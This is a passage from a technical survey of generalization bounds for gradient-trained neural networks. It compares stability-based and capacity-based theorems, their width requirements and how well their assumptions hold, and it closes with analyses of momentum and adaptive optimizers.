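The required width is very large. At $\gamma = 0.1$ and $D = 3$, the factor $1/\gamma^{6D+4}$ alone is $10^{22}$. The logarithm is also raised to the 22nd power, which adds another factor of about $10^{21}$ for $T = 10{,}000$. Even with one hidden layer, the required width is of order $1/\gamma^{10}$, compared with $1/\gamma^4$ in the two-layer theorem.

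The gap bound has another form that needs only the training curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w_T) - L_S(w_T)\big] \le \frac{2.2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_S(w_t)\Big].$$

(The constant should be 2.75, because the step-size limit involves $G_0^2 + \frac14$ and the bound involves $(G_0 + \frac14)^2$.) If the training loss averages 0.05 over $n$ steps, the bound is 0.11. Taheri and colleagues evaluated the formula on networks with two hidden layers of 250 to 600 softplus neurons, trained on 2,000 to 12,000 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The computed curves followed the measured gaps closely.

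They caution that they could not check the width condition. Even if the constant $4\beta_D^2$ were as small as 1, the condition would allow a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons to move a distance of only 0.25. Softplus also violates the assumption that the activation is zero at zero. The agreement therefore suggests that the formula is realistic well outside the conditions of its proof.

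A separate theorem covers noisy labels. After $\sqrt n$ steps, the expected test loss exceeds the best achievable test loss $L(w^*)$ by an amount of order

$$\frac{\|w^* - w_0\|^2 + L(w^*)}{\sqrt n}$$

for a fixed step size. The required width is $\beta_D^2\,n^{3D+3}$. Noise keeps the training loss from vanishing, so the proof must allow the weights to travel further as $n$ grows, and depth raises that distance to a high power. Three hidden layers and 10,000 examples give $n^{12} = 10^{48}$.

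The same paper shows that learning under such conditions can take more examples than learning outside the kernel regime. Taheri and colleagues train a two-layer network with the activation $z^2$ and a step size equal to the width to learn the product of two signs among $d$. After $\log d$ steps on fresh batches, its test accuracy approaches 1 as $d$ grows. The number of examples needed is linear in $d$ up to logarithms, compared with about $d^2$ in the kernel regime. The batch size in the theorem contains the factor $\log^{14} d$, which stays above $d$ until $d$ is about $10^{24}$, but in their experiments batches of $6d$ examples and 20 neurons were enough. The proof tracks the weights directly and does not use stability.

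### Counting neurons near the kink

A ReLU network has no $\rho$ to bound, but each neuron is exactly linear in its weights on either side of its kink. Proofs therefore rely on counting the neurons that start close enough to the kink to switch on or off during training.

Ji and Telgarsky counted these neurons. With standard normal initial weights and inputs of length 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

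$$\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\tau m + \sqrt{m\ln(n/\delta)}$$

of the $m$ neurons start within $\tau$ of the kink on any given training example. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, turn the count into a substitute for weak convexity. Let $w$ and $w'$ be two weight vectors in which no neuron has moved more than $\tau$ from its start. The convexity inequality at $w$ then fails by at most about

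$$\sqrt{\tau}\;\|w - w'\|\;L_S(w).$$

The square root comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over neurons that switch. At most about $\tau m$ neurons switch, and each contributes at most $1/\sqrt m$ times the distance between its two weight vectors. The factor $L_S(w)$ comes from the logistic loss, as in the smooth case, so the error again shrinks as the training loss falls.

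This explains why ReLU networks need more width in these theorems. If good weights lie at distance $r$ from the initial weights, no neuron moves by more than a multiple of $r^2/\sqrt m$. Taking this bound as $\tau$ gives a relative error of order $r^2/m^{1/4}$, which is small only if $m$ exceeds a multiple of $r^8$. For a smooth activation the relative error is of order $r^2/\sqrt m$, so a width of order $r^4$ is enough. When $r$ is of order $1/\gamma$, the required widths are of order $1/\gamma^8$ for ReLU and $1/\gamma^4$ for smooth activations. The stated constants make the ReLU condition much larger. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$ it requires about $10^{20}$ neurons, compared with about $3 \times 10^{12}$ for a tanh network with comparison weights at the same distance.

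To control the generalization gap, Lei and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that gradient descent can reach, as Ji and Telgarsky did. Ji and Telgarsky used only the limit on how far each neuron moves. The 2026 proof describes the reachable region more tightly by also using the fact that the whole weight vector stays within a distance of order $r$ of fixed comparison weights. For each neuron, the proof treats the examples near its kink separately. On the other examples, the neuron's output changes linearly with its weights, and linear functions with weights in a ball of radius $r$ have a complexity of order $r/\sqrt n$. Few examples are near the kink, and at width $r^8$ they add no more than that. The resulting bound is of order $r/\sqrt n$, compared with the earlier estimate of $r^2/\sqrt n$.

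A theorem for smooth losses by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) then bounds the gap, up to logarithms and terms of order $1/n$, by

$$\sqrt{L_S(w)}\;\mathcal R + \mathcal R^2,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the complexity. After a training time of $n$, the training loss is of order $r^2/n$, so both terms are of order $r^2/n$, or $1/(\gamma^2n)$. With the earlier estimate of $\mathcal R$ they would reach $1/(\gamma^4n)$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $10^7$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap bound is 0.03 for Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, 0.001 with the sharper theorem for smooth losses alone, and 0.00001 with both improvements.

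The bound holds with high probability for the test loss averaged over the run. On the XOR data, it gives a test loss of order $d^2/n$.

### Deep ReLU networks

Chen and colleagues had extended the polylogarithmic width requirement to deep ReLU networks before either of these results. Ji and Telgarsky's proof uses the fact that doubling the weights of a two-layer ReLU network doubles its output, which is not true of deeper networks. Chen and colleagues showed instead that a deep network is close enough to linear in its weights near initialization, and that the proof still works with a moderate error in this approximation.

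The error is larger than for smooth activations. Suppose the weights of one layer move by a total distance $R$. The vector of inputs to its $m$ neurons then changes by at most about $R$, while each input is of order 1 in size. A neuron can switch if its input was within $\tau$ of zero, which is true of about $\tau m$ neurons, or if its input changed by more than $\tau$, which is possible for at most $R^2/\tau^2$ of them. The two counts are equal when $\tau = (R^2/m)^{1/3}$, so about $(Rm)^{2/3}$ neurons can switch. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their effect on the output is at most of order

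$$(Rm)^{1/3}\cdot\frac{R}{\sqrt m} = \frac{R^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}}.$$

In the sharpest version of this estimate, depth contributes a factor of $D^{8/3}$. Keeping the error below a constant then requires a width of order $D^{16}R^8$.

Li, Lei and colleagues gave that version in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). Chen and colleagues' proof needs a width of order $D^{22}/\gamma^8$. The new proof reduces the required width by a factor of $D^2$ through a tighter linearization. It gains another factor of $D^4$ by showing that the weights stay within a distance of order $1/\gamma$ of the comparison weights, instead of $\sqrt D/\gamma$.

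The improvement in the gap matters more. According to Taheri and colleagues, Chen and colleagues' bound is the smaller of

$$\frac{4^D}{\gamma^2}\sqrt{\frac mn} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{D^{3/2}}{\gamma^2\sqrt n} + \frac{D^{11/3}}{\gamma^2m^{1/6}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt m$ comes from a norm that adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. If a movement of total size $R$ spreads evenly over $m$ columns, that norm is $\sqrt m\,R$. At $D = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the training theorem requires a width of $3 \times 10^{18}$. At that width, the expression with $\sqrt{m/n}$ is useless unless there are more examples than neurons, and the other expression contains a term of about 4.7 that more data does not reduce. That term falls below 1 only when the width exceeds $3 \times 10^{22}$. The difficulty comes from reusing data, since Chen and colleagues had already obtained a test error of order $1/n$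 at polylogarithmic width for SGD that uses each example once.

Li and colleagues obtain an average test loss of order $D^6/(\gamma^2n)$ for full gradient descent, and state a width of order $D^{16}/\gamma^8$ up to a factor of the input dimension $d$ and logarithms. They remove the exponential dependence on depth with a covering argument. They show that near the initial weights each layer's output changes by at most order $D^2R/\sqrt m$ on a finite set of points, chosen so that every input on the sphere is close to one of them. The spacing has to be exponentially small in $D$, which requires a huge number of points, but the width depends only on the logarithm of that number. More precisely, the final bound on test loss is of order $D^4(1 + \gamma D^2)/(\gamma^2n)$ times $\log^2T$. For $D = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, leaving out the unknown constant, it falls below 1 at about 3.5 million examples.

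The proof by Li and colleagues is less secure where it bounds the Rademacher complexity than elsewhere. They write the change in the output as a sum over layers, each term being a matrix times the change in that layer's weights. They bound the size of these matrices and conclude that the complexity is of order $D^2/\sqrt n$ times the radius of the region. This would follow if the matrices were the same for every network in the region, because the output would then be linear in the weights. But the matrices contain the trained weights and the pattern of active neurons, so they can vary with the random signs that define the complexity, even if their size is bounded. The safe alternative is to fix the matrices at their initial values and count the difference as an error of order $1/m^{1/6}$ on each example. That error is below $1/\sqrt n$ only if the width grows like $n^3$. The rate in $n$ would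 stay the same, but the width would no longer be polylogarithmic. For two layers, Lei and colleagues avoid this width requirement by treating each neuron separately.

The table compares the results for NTK-separable data. It omits constants, logarithms and the factor $d$, and uses the width conditions as stated.

| Result | Network | Method | Width | At $\gamma = 0.1$, $D = 3$ | Generalization gap |
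|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | capacity | $1/\gamma^8$ | $10^8$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | two-layer smooth | stability | $1/\gamma^4$ | $10^4$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 | two-layer ReLU | capacity | $1/\gamma^8$ | $10^8$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU | capacity | $D^{22}/\gamma^8$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ | $e^{O(D)}\sqrt{m/n}/\gamma^2$ |
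| Taheri and colleagues | deep smooth | stability | $1/\gamma^{6D+4}$ | $10^{22}$ | $e^{O(D)}/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | capacity | $D^{16}/\gamma^8$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | $D^6/(\gamma^2n)$ |

Chen and colleagues count the output layer in the depth, so for three hidden layers their condition is closer to $2 \times 10^{21}$.

### The objection to capacity bounds

The return of capacity bounds is surprising because Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019) that these bounds can fail even when they cover only the models that gradient descent is likely to produce.

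Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input consists of a weak signal that gives the label and a long vector of random noise. Gradient descent learns the signal but also absorbs the noise of the training examples. This does little harm on new inputs because their noise is almost perpendicular to the absorbed noise. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the new dataset is exactly as likely as the original, yet the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong. A capacity bound has to hold for all likely models on all likely datasets, including this pair, so it must be close to 1 even though the true gap is small. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that in trained networks the weight norms in existing bounds grew with the number of examples, so the bounds rose while the test error fell.

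The bounds of order $1/(\gamma^2n)$ are consistent with the example because its signal weakens as the dataset grows. The margin relative to input length is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $\gamma^2n$ stays constant and the bound never becomes informative. When the margin stays fixed, the weights need to move only a distance of order $(\log T)/\gamma$ however large the dataset, and the region around the comparison weights is small enough for a capacity bound to work. The theorem for smooth losses also helps, because the bound for each model depends on that model's own training loss.

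The empirical part of the objection remains. If the squared distance that a real network's weights move grows almost as fast as $n$, then a bound of order $r^2/n$ hardly falls with more data. The stability bounds have the same problem because they contain the same ratio.

### Regression at the kernel's rate

For regression with noisy labels, the stability bounds for two-layer networks give an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. Kernel methods can do better when the target function is smooth. Let $b > 0$ measure that smoothness relative to the kernel, with $b = \frac12$ if the target lies in the kernel's own space of functions. Let $q$, between 0 and 1, measure the kernel's capacity, with $q = 1$ as the case that covers every bounded kernel. The best possible rate over all such problems is

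$$n^{-\frac{2b}{2b+q}},$$

and gradient descent on the kernel reaches it if $2b + q > 1$. With $q = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 for $b = \frac12$ and 0.002 for $b = 1$, ignoring constants.

Two papers from June 2026 show that deep networks reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers ReLU networks, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers bounded smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. Both proofs compare the network with gradient descent on the infinite-width NTK, using the same data and step size. They show that the network's predictions stay close to the kernel's and then apply known results for kernels, without bounding a generalization gap for the network itself.

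The comparison goes through two intermediate predictors, the network's linear approximation and gradient descent on the random kernel of the finite network. The passage from the random kernel to its infinite-width limit uses a stability result of an unusual kind, in which the kernel changes and the data stay fixed. If two kernels differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every pair of inputs, the two predictors differ by at most order $(\eta T)^2\epsilon$. For smooth activations, the total squared difference between network and kernel is at most of order

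$$\frac{C^D d\,(\eta T)^4}{m},$$

where $C$ depends on the activation. For ReLU networks it falls only like $1/m^{1/3}$, but it depends polynomially on depth.

The widths follow from requiring this difference to be below the kernel's own error, which is reached after a training time of $n^{1/(2b+q)}$. For smooth activations, the width is of order $C^Dd\,n^{(2b+4)/(2b+q)}$. At $b = \frac12$, $q = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the width is $10^{10}$ times $C^Dd$. The 2022 stability bound for two layers requires about $10^6$ neurons for the same rate. The ReLU theorem requires about $5 \times 10^{36}$ neurons per layer for three hidden layers.

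Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment in the smooth case, with inputs on a sphere in five dimensions and widths from 64 to 512. Wider networks stayed closer to the kernel predictor throughout training, and their test errors approached the kernel's. These widths are far below those in the theorem.

These results depend less on depth than the papers' titles suggest. Both papers initialize the last hidden layer with pairs of identical neurons that have opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero. This also makes the initial gradient zero in all earlier layers, as Zhou and colleagues note for the smooth case. To first order, gradient descent then trains only the last hidden layer, on random features that the earlier layers compute. Li and colleagues use the same initialization, so their margin $\gamma$ also comes from the last hidden layer alone. They say, however, that other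 initializations would not change their main results.

The linearization error in the proof for smooth networks corresponds to a Hessian of order $C^DR/\sqrt m$ at distance $R$, which grows linearly with $R$ rather than as $R^{3D}$. Stability analysis could use a bound of this form. If one held for the networks of Taheri and colleagues, their argument would need a width of order $C^D/\gamma^6$, with a different constant $C$, instead of $1/\gamma^{6D+4}$. Neither group has carried this out.

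### Attention heads in place of neurons

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-Head Attention* (Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2023) extends the stability argument to attention, the component of transformer models that computes weighted averages over the elements of a sequence. The network adds up the outputs of $H$ parallel attention heads and scales the sum by $1/\sqrt H$. Each head has its own weights, so the Hessian again splits into one block per head, and the scaling makes each block's magnitude about $1/\sqrt H$. The softmax function that sets the averaging weights is smooth, so the second derivatives are bounded for bounded inputs.

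The rest of the proof follows the two-layer one, with attention heads in place of neurons. The logistic loss makes the training loss self-bounded weakly convex, and a polylogarithmic number of heads is enough for a generalization gap of order $1/n$, up to logarithms, if weights near initialization fit the data. Deora and colleagues verify this condition for a simple data model in which some elements of the sequence carry the label and others are noise. Their model has one attention layer, while transformers stack many, and with 12 heads $1/\sqrt H$ is still 0.29.

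### What stability still offers

Stability arguments give the smallest width requirements for two-layer networks. The stability proof also works from any initial weights, including pretrained ones. The ReLU proofs rely on counting the neurons near the kink, which requires random normal initial weights.

Stability proofs also allow a freer choice of comparison weights. A capacity bound requires a region of possible models chosen independently of the data, so the comparison weights at its centre cannot depend on the sample, as Lei and colleagues explicitly assume. In a stability proof, these weights may differ from one training set to the next, and the bound contains their average squared distance from the initial weights. The final bound is also easier to evaluate, since it needs only the sum of the training losses along the run, and it applies to the last iterate.

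The stability proofs that achieve the rate $1/(\gamma^2n)$ for networks exclude the ReLU. Ma and colleagues' 2026 stability bound covers homogeneous ReLU networks, but at a slower rate. The guarantees for deep and two-layer smooth networks also hold only on average over training sets. The theorems that turn stability into a high-probability guarantee need uniform stability, which these data-dependent proofs do not provide. By Markov's inequality, an expected test loss of 0.01 implies only that the loss is below 0.1 for at least nine training sets in ten, while the capacity bounds grow only logarithmically in the inverse of the failure probability.

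## How the assumptions compare with networks as they are trained

The stability proofs for networks assume that the loss has little negative curvature, that gradient steps are short relative to the positive curvature, and that the weights stay close to where they started. The proofs also cover only plain gradient descent and SGD, while practitioners often train with momentum or adaptive step sizes. Experiments on networks of ordinary size partly support the assumption about negative curvature but contradict the one about step sizes.

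### Negative curvature, measured

Researchers measured the Hessians of trained networks before anyone used weak convexity to prove stability for such networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues trained four networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 neurons per hidden layer, and computed their Hessians exactly (*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, 2017). Some eigenvalues were still negative long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. The share of negative eigenvalues did not change as the width grew.

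In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) estimated the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for much larger networks and tracked it through training. For ResNet-32 (460,000 weights) on CIFAR-10, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the initial weights but disappeared within about 400 steps, less than 1% of training. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, however, still had a noticeable share of negative eigenvalues late in training.

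These plots are too coarse to test the stability theorems. The method blurs each eigenvalue into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003. A run of 40,000 steps at step size 0.1 has a training time of 4,000, so the exponent $\eta T\rho$ stays below 1 only if $\rho$ is below 0.00025. Negative curvature ten times that size would be hard to tell from zero in such a plot. The early phase can also have a large effect despite being short, because the exponent sums $\eta\rho$ over all steps. If $\rho$ were 1 for the first 400 steps, those steps would add 40 to the exponent and allow the distance between two runs to grow by a factor of $10^{17}$.

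Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Training Accelerates Convergence of Testing Error Over SGD*, tested a weak convexity condition from one of their convergence proofs, which requires $\rho$ to be at most a quarter of the PL constant $\mu$. They trained ResNets and a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the ELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and estimated the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at several points during training. They concluded that the condition does not seem to hold. Because their estimates of $\mu$ were far below 1, the condition could fail even with a small $\rho$.

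In the same experiments, a different form of near-convexity did hold. At 200 points along the run, Yuan and colleagues compared the two sides of

$$\langle \nabla L_S(w_t),\, w_t - u\rangle \;\ge\; L_S(w_t) - L_S(u),$$

where $u$ was the solution that the same kind of training reached after 200,000 steps. The left side was the larger one. The convergence proofs for wide networks need this inequality, up to a small error, so the experiment supports the part of the theory that bounds the training loss. The choice of $u$ was favourable, though, since it was the point the run was heading for. Bounding the generalization gap also requires the curvature between two runs on slightly different datasets, which this experiment did not measure.

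For ReLU networks, Hessian eigenvalues that are at most slightly negative would not imply a small $\rho$, because the Hessian at a point does not capture the curvature at the kinks. Yuan and colleagues did not compute the smallest eigenvalue for their ReLU networks because their method, which takes differences between gradients at nearby points, did not converge.

According to *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian near a minimum should on average be proportional to the training loss, and in its experiments their sum grew linearly with the loss. Taheri and Thrampoulidis's self-bounded weak convexity has the same dependence on the loss, but it concerns the smallest eigenvalue instead of the sum.

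For the squared loss, *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) argues that all but the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian shrink like $1/\sqrt m$ with one hidden layer and like $1/m$ with more, and the experiments agreed. The difference comes from the number of weights. In the part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues, the squared eigenvalues add up to a quantity of order 1 at any width. A deep network spreads this sum over on the order of $m^2$ weights, and a two-layer network over only on the order of $m$, so a typical eigenvalue is smaller in the deep network. But stability depends on the smallest eigenvalue, and the proven bound on it for deep networks still falls only like $1/\sqrt m$.

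*On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the loss seldom curves downwards along the gradient during SGD, and that in wide networks the positive part of the Hessian seems to dominate during crucial parts of training. This is encouraging, but the line between two paired runs need not point along the gradient.

There is little evidence from current language models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using 64-token passages from the WikiText-2 dataset. They found "extremely large negative eigenvalues", but published only a plot and did not state the values. They call the plot only indicative, because they do not know what data the model trained on and could run only ten iterations of the estimation method. Even if the estimate is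 right, it does not conflict with self-bounded weak convexity, because nobody can predict the next word of unfamiliar text with certainty, so the loss and the bound on $\rho$ both stay well above zero.

Granziol and Juarev also tested how strongly the layers interact. For a language model with 28 layers and about 600 million weights, they multiplied the loss's Hessian by random vectors, with and without the entries that connect different layers. Leaving those entries out changed the result by 94% on average. The two-layer proofs work because the network's Hessian splits into one block per neuron. The experiment does not test that splitting exactly, because the loss's Hessian also contains the $g''$ part, which couples the layers of any network. But it gives no reason to expect the Hessians of deep networks to split up in the same way.

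### Step sizes and the edge of stability

The weak convexity proofs require a step size below a limit such as $2/\beta$, so that positive curvature cannot push two runs apart. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that full-batch gradient descent on ordinary networks tends to violate this condition.

In a valley with curvature $h$ at its bottom, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta h$. The iterates settle if $h$ is below $2/\eta$, but if it is above, they jump back and forth across the valley in growing leaps. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The training loss then rose on some steps but still fell over longer stretches. They called this regime the edge of stability.

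A smaller step size does not reliably restore the assumption, because it also raises the level $2/\eta$ to which the curvature can climb. Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that overparameterized networks have no global upper limit on the curvature that could be used to choose a safe step size in advance.

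At the edge of stability, $\eta\beta$ is about 2, which violates the step-size conditions of most proofs that use weak convexity. Richards and Rabbat's bound on the test loss and the squared-loss results of Richards and Kuzborskij require $\eta\beta \le \frac12$, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis require $\eta\beta \le 1$. The squared-loss proof also requires that the training loss never rise, which does not hold at the edge of stability. Hardt and colleagues' non-convex theorem has no such limit on the step size, but its expansion factor $1 + \eta\beta$ would be about 3 per step.

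It is less clear how much the violation harms actual stability. If the average curvature between two runs stayed 5% above $2/\eta$ in some direction, their distance in that direction would grow by 10% per step. But the curvature moves above and below $2/\eta$, so the distance may grow on some steps and shrink on others. Existing proofs do not track the net effect.

The observation does not contradict the theorems, because a network that meets their conditions never reaches the edge of stability. With step size 1, the edge is at a curvature of 2. For the wide tanh network with the logistic loss, the curvature is at most about 0.25 everywhere, because the architecture limits the size of the network's gradients. The rise in curvature that Cohen and colleagues saw therefore indicates that ordinary networks are not close to linear in their weights during training.

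### Two meanings of "stability"

"Stability" in this phrase refers to the training dynamics on a single dataset. A minimum is dynamically stable if gradient descent that starts slightly away from it does not move further away. Algorithmic stability instead compares training on two datasets that differ in one example.

Dynamical stability and algorithmic stability can each occur without the other. In the one-weight example of Charles and Papailiopoulos, both valleys can be dynamically stable for a small enough step size, but full gradient descent is algorithmically unstable when it starts near the ridge, because replacing one training example can send it into the other valley. Conversely, if two runs start from the same weights and their training sets differ in one example, they are at most $2\eta G/n$ apart after a single full gradient step, however sharply the loss curves.

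Dynamical stability might still explain generalization in a different way, by ruling out sharp solutions. With the squared loss and one-dimensional inputs, earlier work by Qiao and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks cannot overfit if the largest eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. Qiao and Wang show that this fails for the logistic loss. They place $n$ equally spaced inputs between $-1$ and $1$, give them arbitrary labels, and construct a network whose output has size $q$ and the correct sign at every training point. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most of order

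$$(n^2 q + 1)\,e^{-q}.$$

For 100 points and $q = 20$, this is about 0.0004, ignoring constants. Gradient descent could stay at such a solution with step sizes up to about 5,000, even if all the labels were random. The solution is flat because the curvature of the logistic loss, like its slope, approaches zero as predictions become more confident.

Qiao and Wang also prove that flat solutions with bounded weights do not overfit and that, under further conditions, flat solutions are close to optimal in the range of inputs where the network is still uncertain. These theorems apply to every solution with the stated properties, but they do not show that gradient descent finds one.

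### Weights that barely move and features that change

A network's hidden neurons compute features of the input. Training can leave these features almost as they were at random initialization and adjust only how they combine, as a kernel method does, or it can change the features themselves. The network scaling $1/m^c$ largely determines which happens in a wide network.

Changing the output of a tanh network by 1 requires moving the weights a total distance of at least $m^{c-1/2}$, or $m^{c-1}$ per neuron if the movement is spread evenly. With standard normal initial weights, each neuron's input is of order 1, so a movement of 0.01 hardly affects the feature, while a movement of 1 changes it substantially. The network's gradient shrinks as $c$ rises, so the step size has to grow like $m^{2c-1}$ for the output to change at the same speed. The table uses that step size with 10,000 neurons,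 100 steps and the logistic loss, for which $\rho \le 0.77/m^c$.

| Scaling $c$ | Step size | Movement per neuron | Bound on the exponent $\eta T\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 0.65 | 16 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 77 |

Richards and Rabbat conclude that a larger $c$ makes wide networks more stable. This is right for a fixed training time, but at a fixed speed of learning a larger $c$ makes them less stable. The last two columns scale as $m^{c-1}$, so for a fixed number of steps the stability bound is small only when the features barely change. At $c = 1$, extra width does not reduce the exponent.

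Ordinary networks often lie between these extremes even when they use the scaling $c = \frac12$. The weights may have to move a distance of 10 or more to fit a classification problem confidently. With 500 neurons, that is about 0.45 per neuron, which is not small compared with the neurons' initial inputs. With a million neurons, it would be 0.01 per neuron.

A theory of generalization should explain feature change, since this change lets networks learn rules such as the product of two signs from far fewer examples than a kernel method needs. Richards and Rabbat cite studies in which stronger scaling gave gradient descent a richer implicit bias, meaning a preference for certain solutions among those that fit the data. The stability bounds built on weak convexity do little to explain these advantages, because they require widths that keep the features nearly fixed.

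### Momentum

Many training runs use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. In Polyak's version, with momentum parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and a stochastic gradient $g_t$,

$$p_t = \theta\,p_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,p_t.$$

With momentum, each gradient also affects later steps and eventually moves the weights by $\eta/(1-\theta)$ times its length. For the common choice $\theta = 0.9$, a step size of 0.01 therefore acts in the long run like one of 0.1 without momentum. Nesterov's version computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights.

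Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalization, and several later results pointed that way. For full gradient descent on convex quadratic losses, Chen, Jin and Yu bounded the uniform stability of Polyak's method by a quantity of order $\eta T/n$, as without momentum, but their bound for Nesterov's method was of order $\eta T^2/n$. They conjectured that both bounds extend to all convex losses. Attia and Koren refuted this for Nesterov's method. They constructed a smooth, convex and Lipschitz problem on which its uniform stability constant grows exponentially with the number of steps. For SGD with Polyak's momentum, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues proved an upper bound for strongly convex losses, but only for very small values of $\theta$. They also found a convex problem on which the uniform stability constant is at least

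$$\frac{2\eta G^2}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(T-j)\,\theta^j \approx \frac{2G^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\eta T}{1-\theta}.$$

Plain SGD with the longer step size $\eta/(1-\theta)$ has the same worst-case constant, so the example does not show that momentum does more harm than longer steps do.

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved a general positive result. They assume that the loss on each example is convex, smooth and nonnegative, and they need no finite Lipschitz constant. For Polyak's momentum with any $\theta$ in $[0, 1)$, the runs on a dataset and on a copy with example $i$ replaced satisfy

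$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{T+1} - w_{T+1}^{(i)}\|^2 \le \Big(\frac{2(1+\theta)^2}{(1-\theta)^3} + \frac{T}{(1-\theta)^2 n}\Big)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}[L_S(w_t)].$$

Lei and colleagues summarize this as momentum worsening stability by a factor of at most order $1/(1-\theta)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 at $\theta = 0.9$. This factor compares runs with the same $\eta$, but it is fairer to give plain SGD the longer step $\eta/(1-\theta)$, which removes much of the difference. If the training losses are the same, the bound on the distance at $\theta = 0.9$ is then about 5 times that of plain SGD after one pass over the data and 1.5 times after 50 passes.

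With suitable step sizes and about $n/(1-\theta)$ steps, the average of the weights has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/n$ if the best possible test loss is below $1/n$. Nesterov's method satisfies similar bounds. These results are compatible with those of Attia and Koren, who studied full gradients and the worst case over datasets, because Lei and colleagues use gradients on random examples and average over datasets. Lei and colleagues also allow momentum that changes over time, as in Attia and Koren's example, and show that on-average instability then grows at most polynomially.

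The step-size condition is strict, requiring $\eta \le (1-\theta)^2/(\beta(1+\theta)(3-\theta))$, which is $0.0025/\beta$ at $\theta = 0.9$. Momentum makes the effective step size 10 times larger, but the resulting limit is still 13 times smaller than the one the same theorem gives for plain SGD.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes convexity, so it does not cover networks. A quadratic with curvature $-\rho$ illustrates what an extension would involve. The distance between two runs grows by a factor of $1 + \eta\rho$ per step without momentum and about $1 + \eta\rho/(1-\theta)$ with it. The exponent $\eta T\rho$ would then become $\eta T\rho/(1-\theta)$, so at $\theta = 0.9$ and the same $\eta$, a condition of the form $m \ge (\eta T)^2$ would require 100 times the width.

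### Adaptive step sizes

Adaptive methods such as Adam give each weight its own step size. They keep a running average $v_t$ of each weight's squared gradients and divide the step by its square root:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \epsilon}}.$$

The symbol $\beta_2$ is the usual name for the averaging parameter and is unrelated to smoothness. Replacing a training example now changes both the weights and the step sizes, so a stability proof has to track both changes.

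Nguyen, Reddi and colleagues (2022) analyzed the stability of adaptive methods without momentum in *On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods*. They found that a larger $\beta_2$ makes the algorithm more stable because one unusual gradient has less influence on later steps. Their experiments supported this and also showed that weight decay improves Adam's stability and generalization.

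The theorem has the weaknesses of the 2016 result, including its use of worst-case uniform stability and step sizes $c/t$, and some new ones. For a constant $\beta_2$, the bound contains the factor $e^{(1-\beta_2)D_2T}$, where $D_2$ is at least 1.5. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a standard setting, this factor is at least 4.5 after 1,000 steps and about 3 million after 10,000. The bound grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\beta_2$ approaches 1 during training, with $1 - \beta_2$ shrinking like $1/t$, as in the older method Adagrad.

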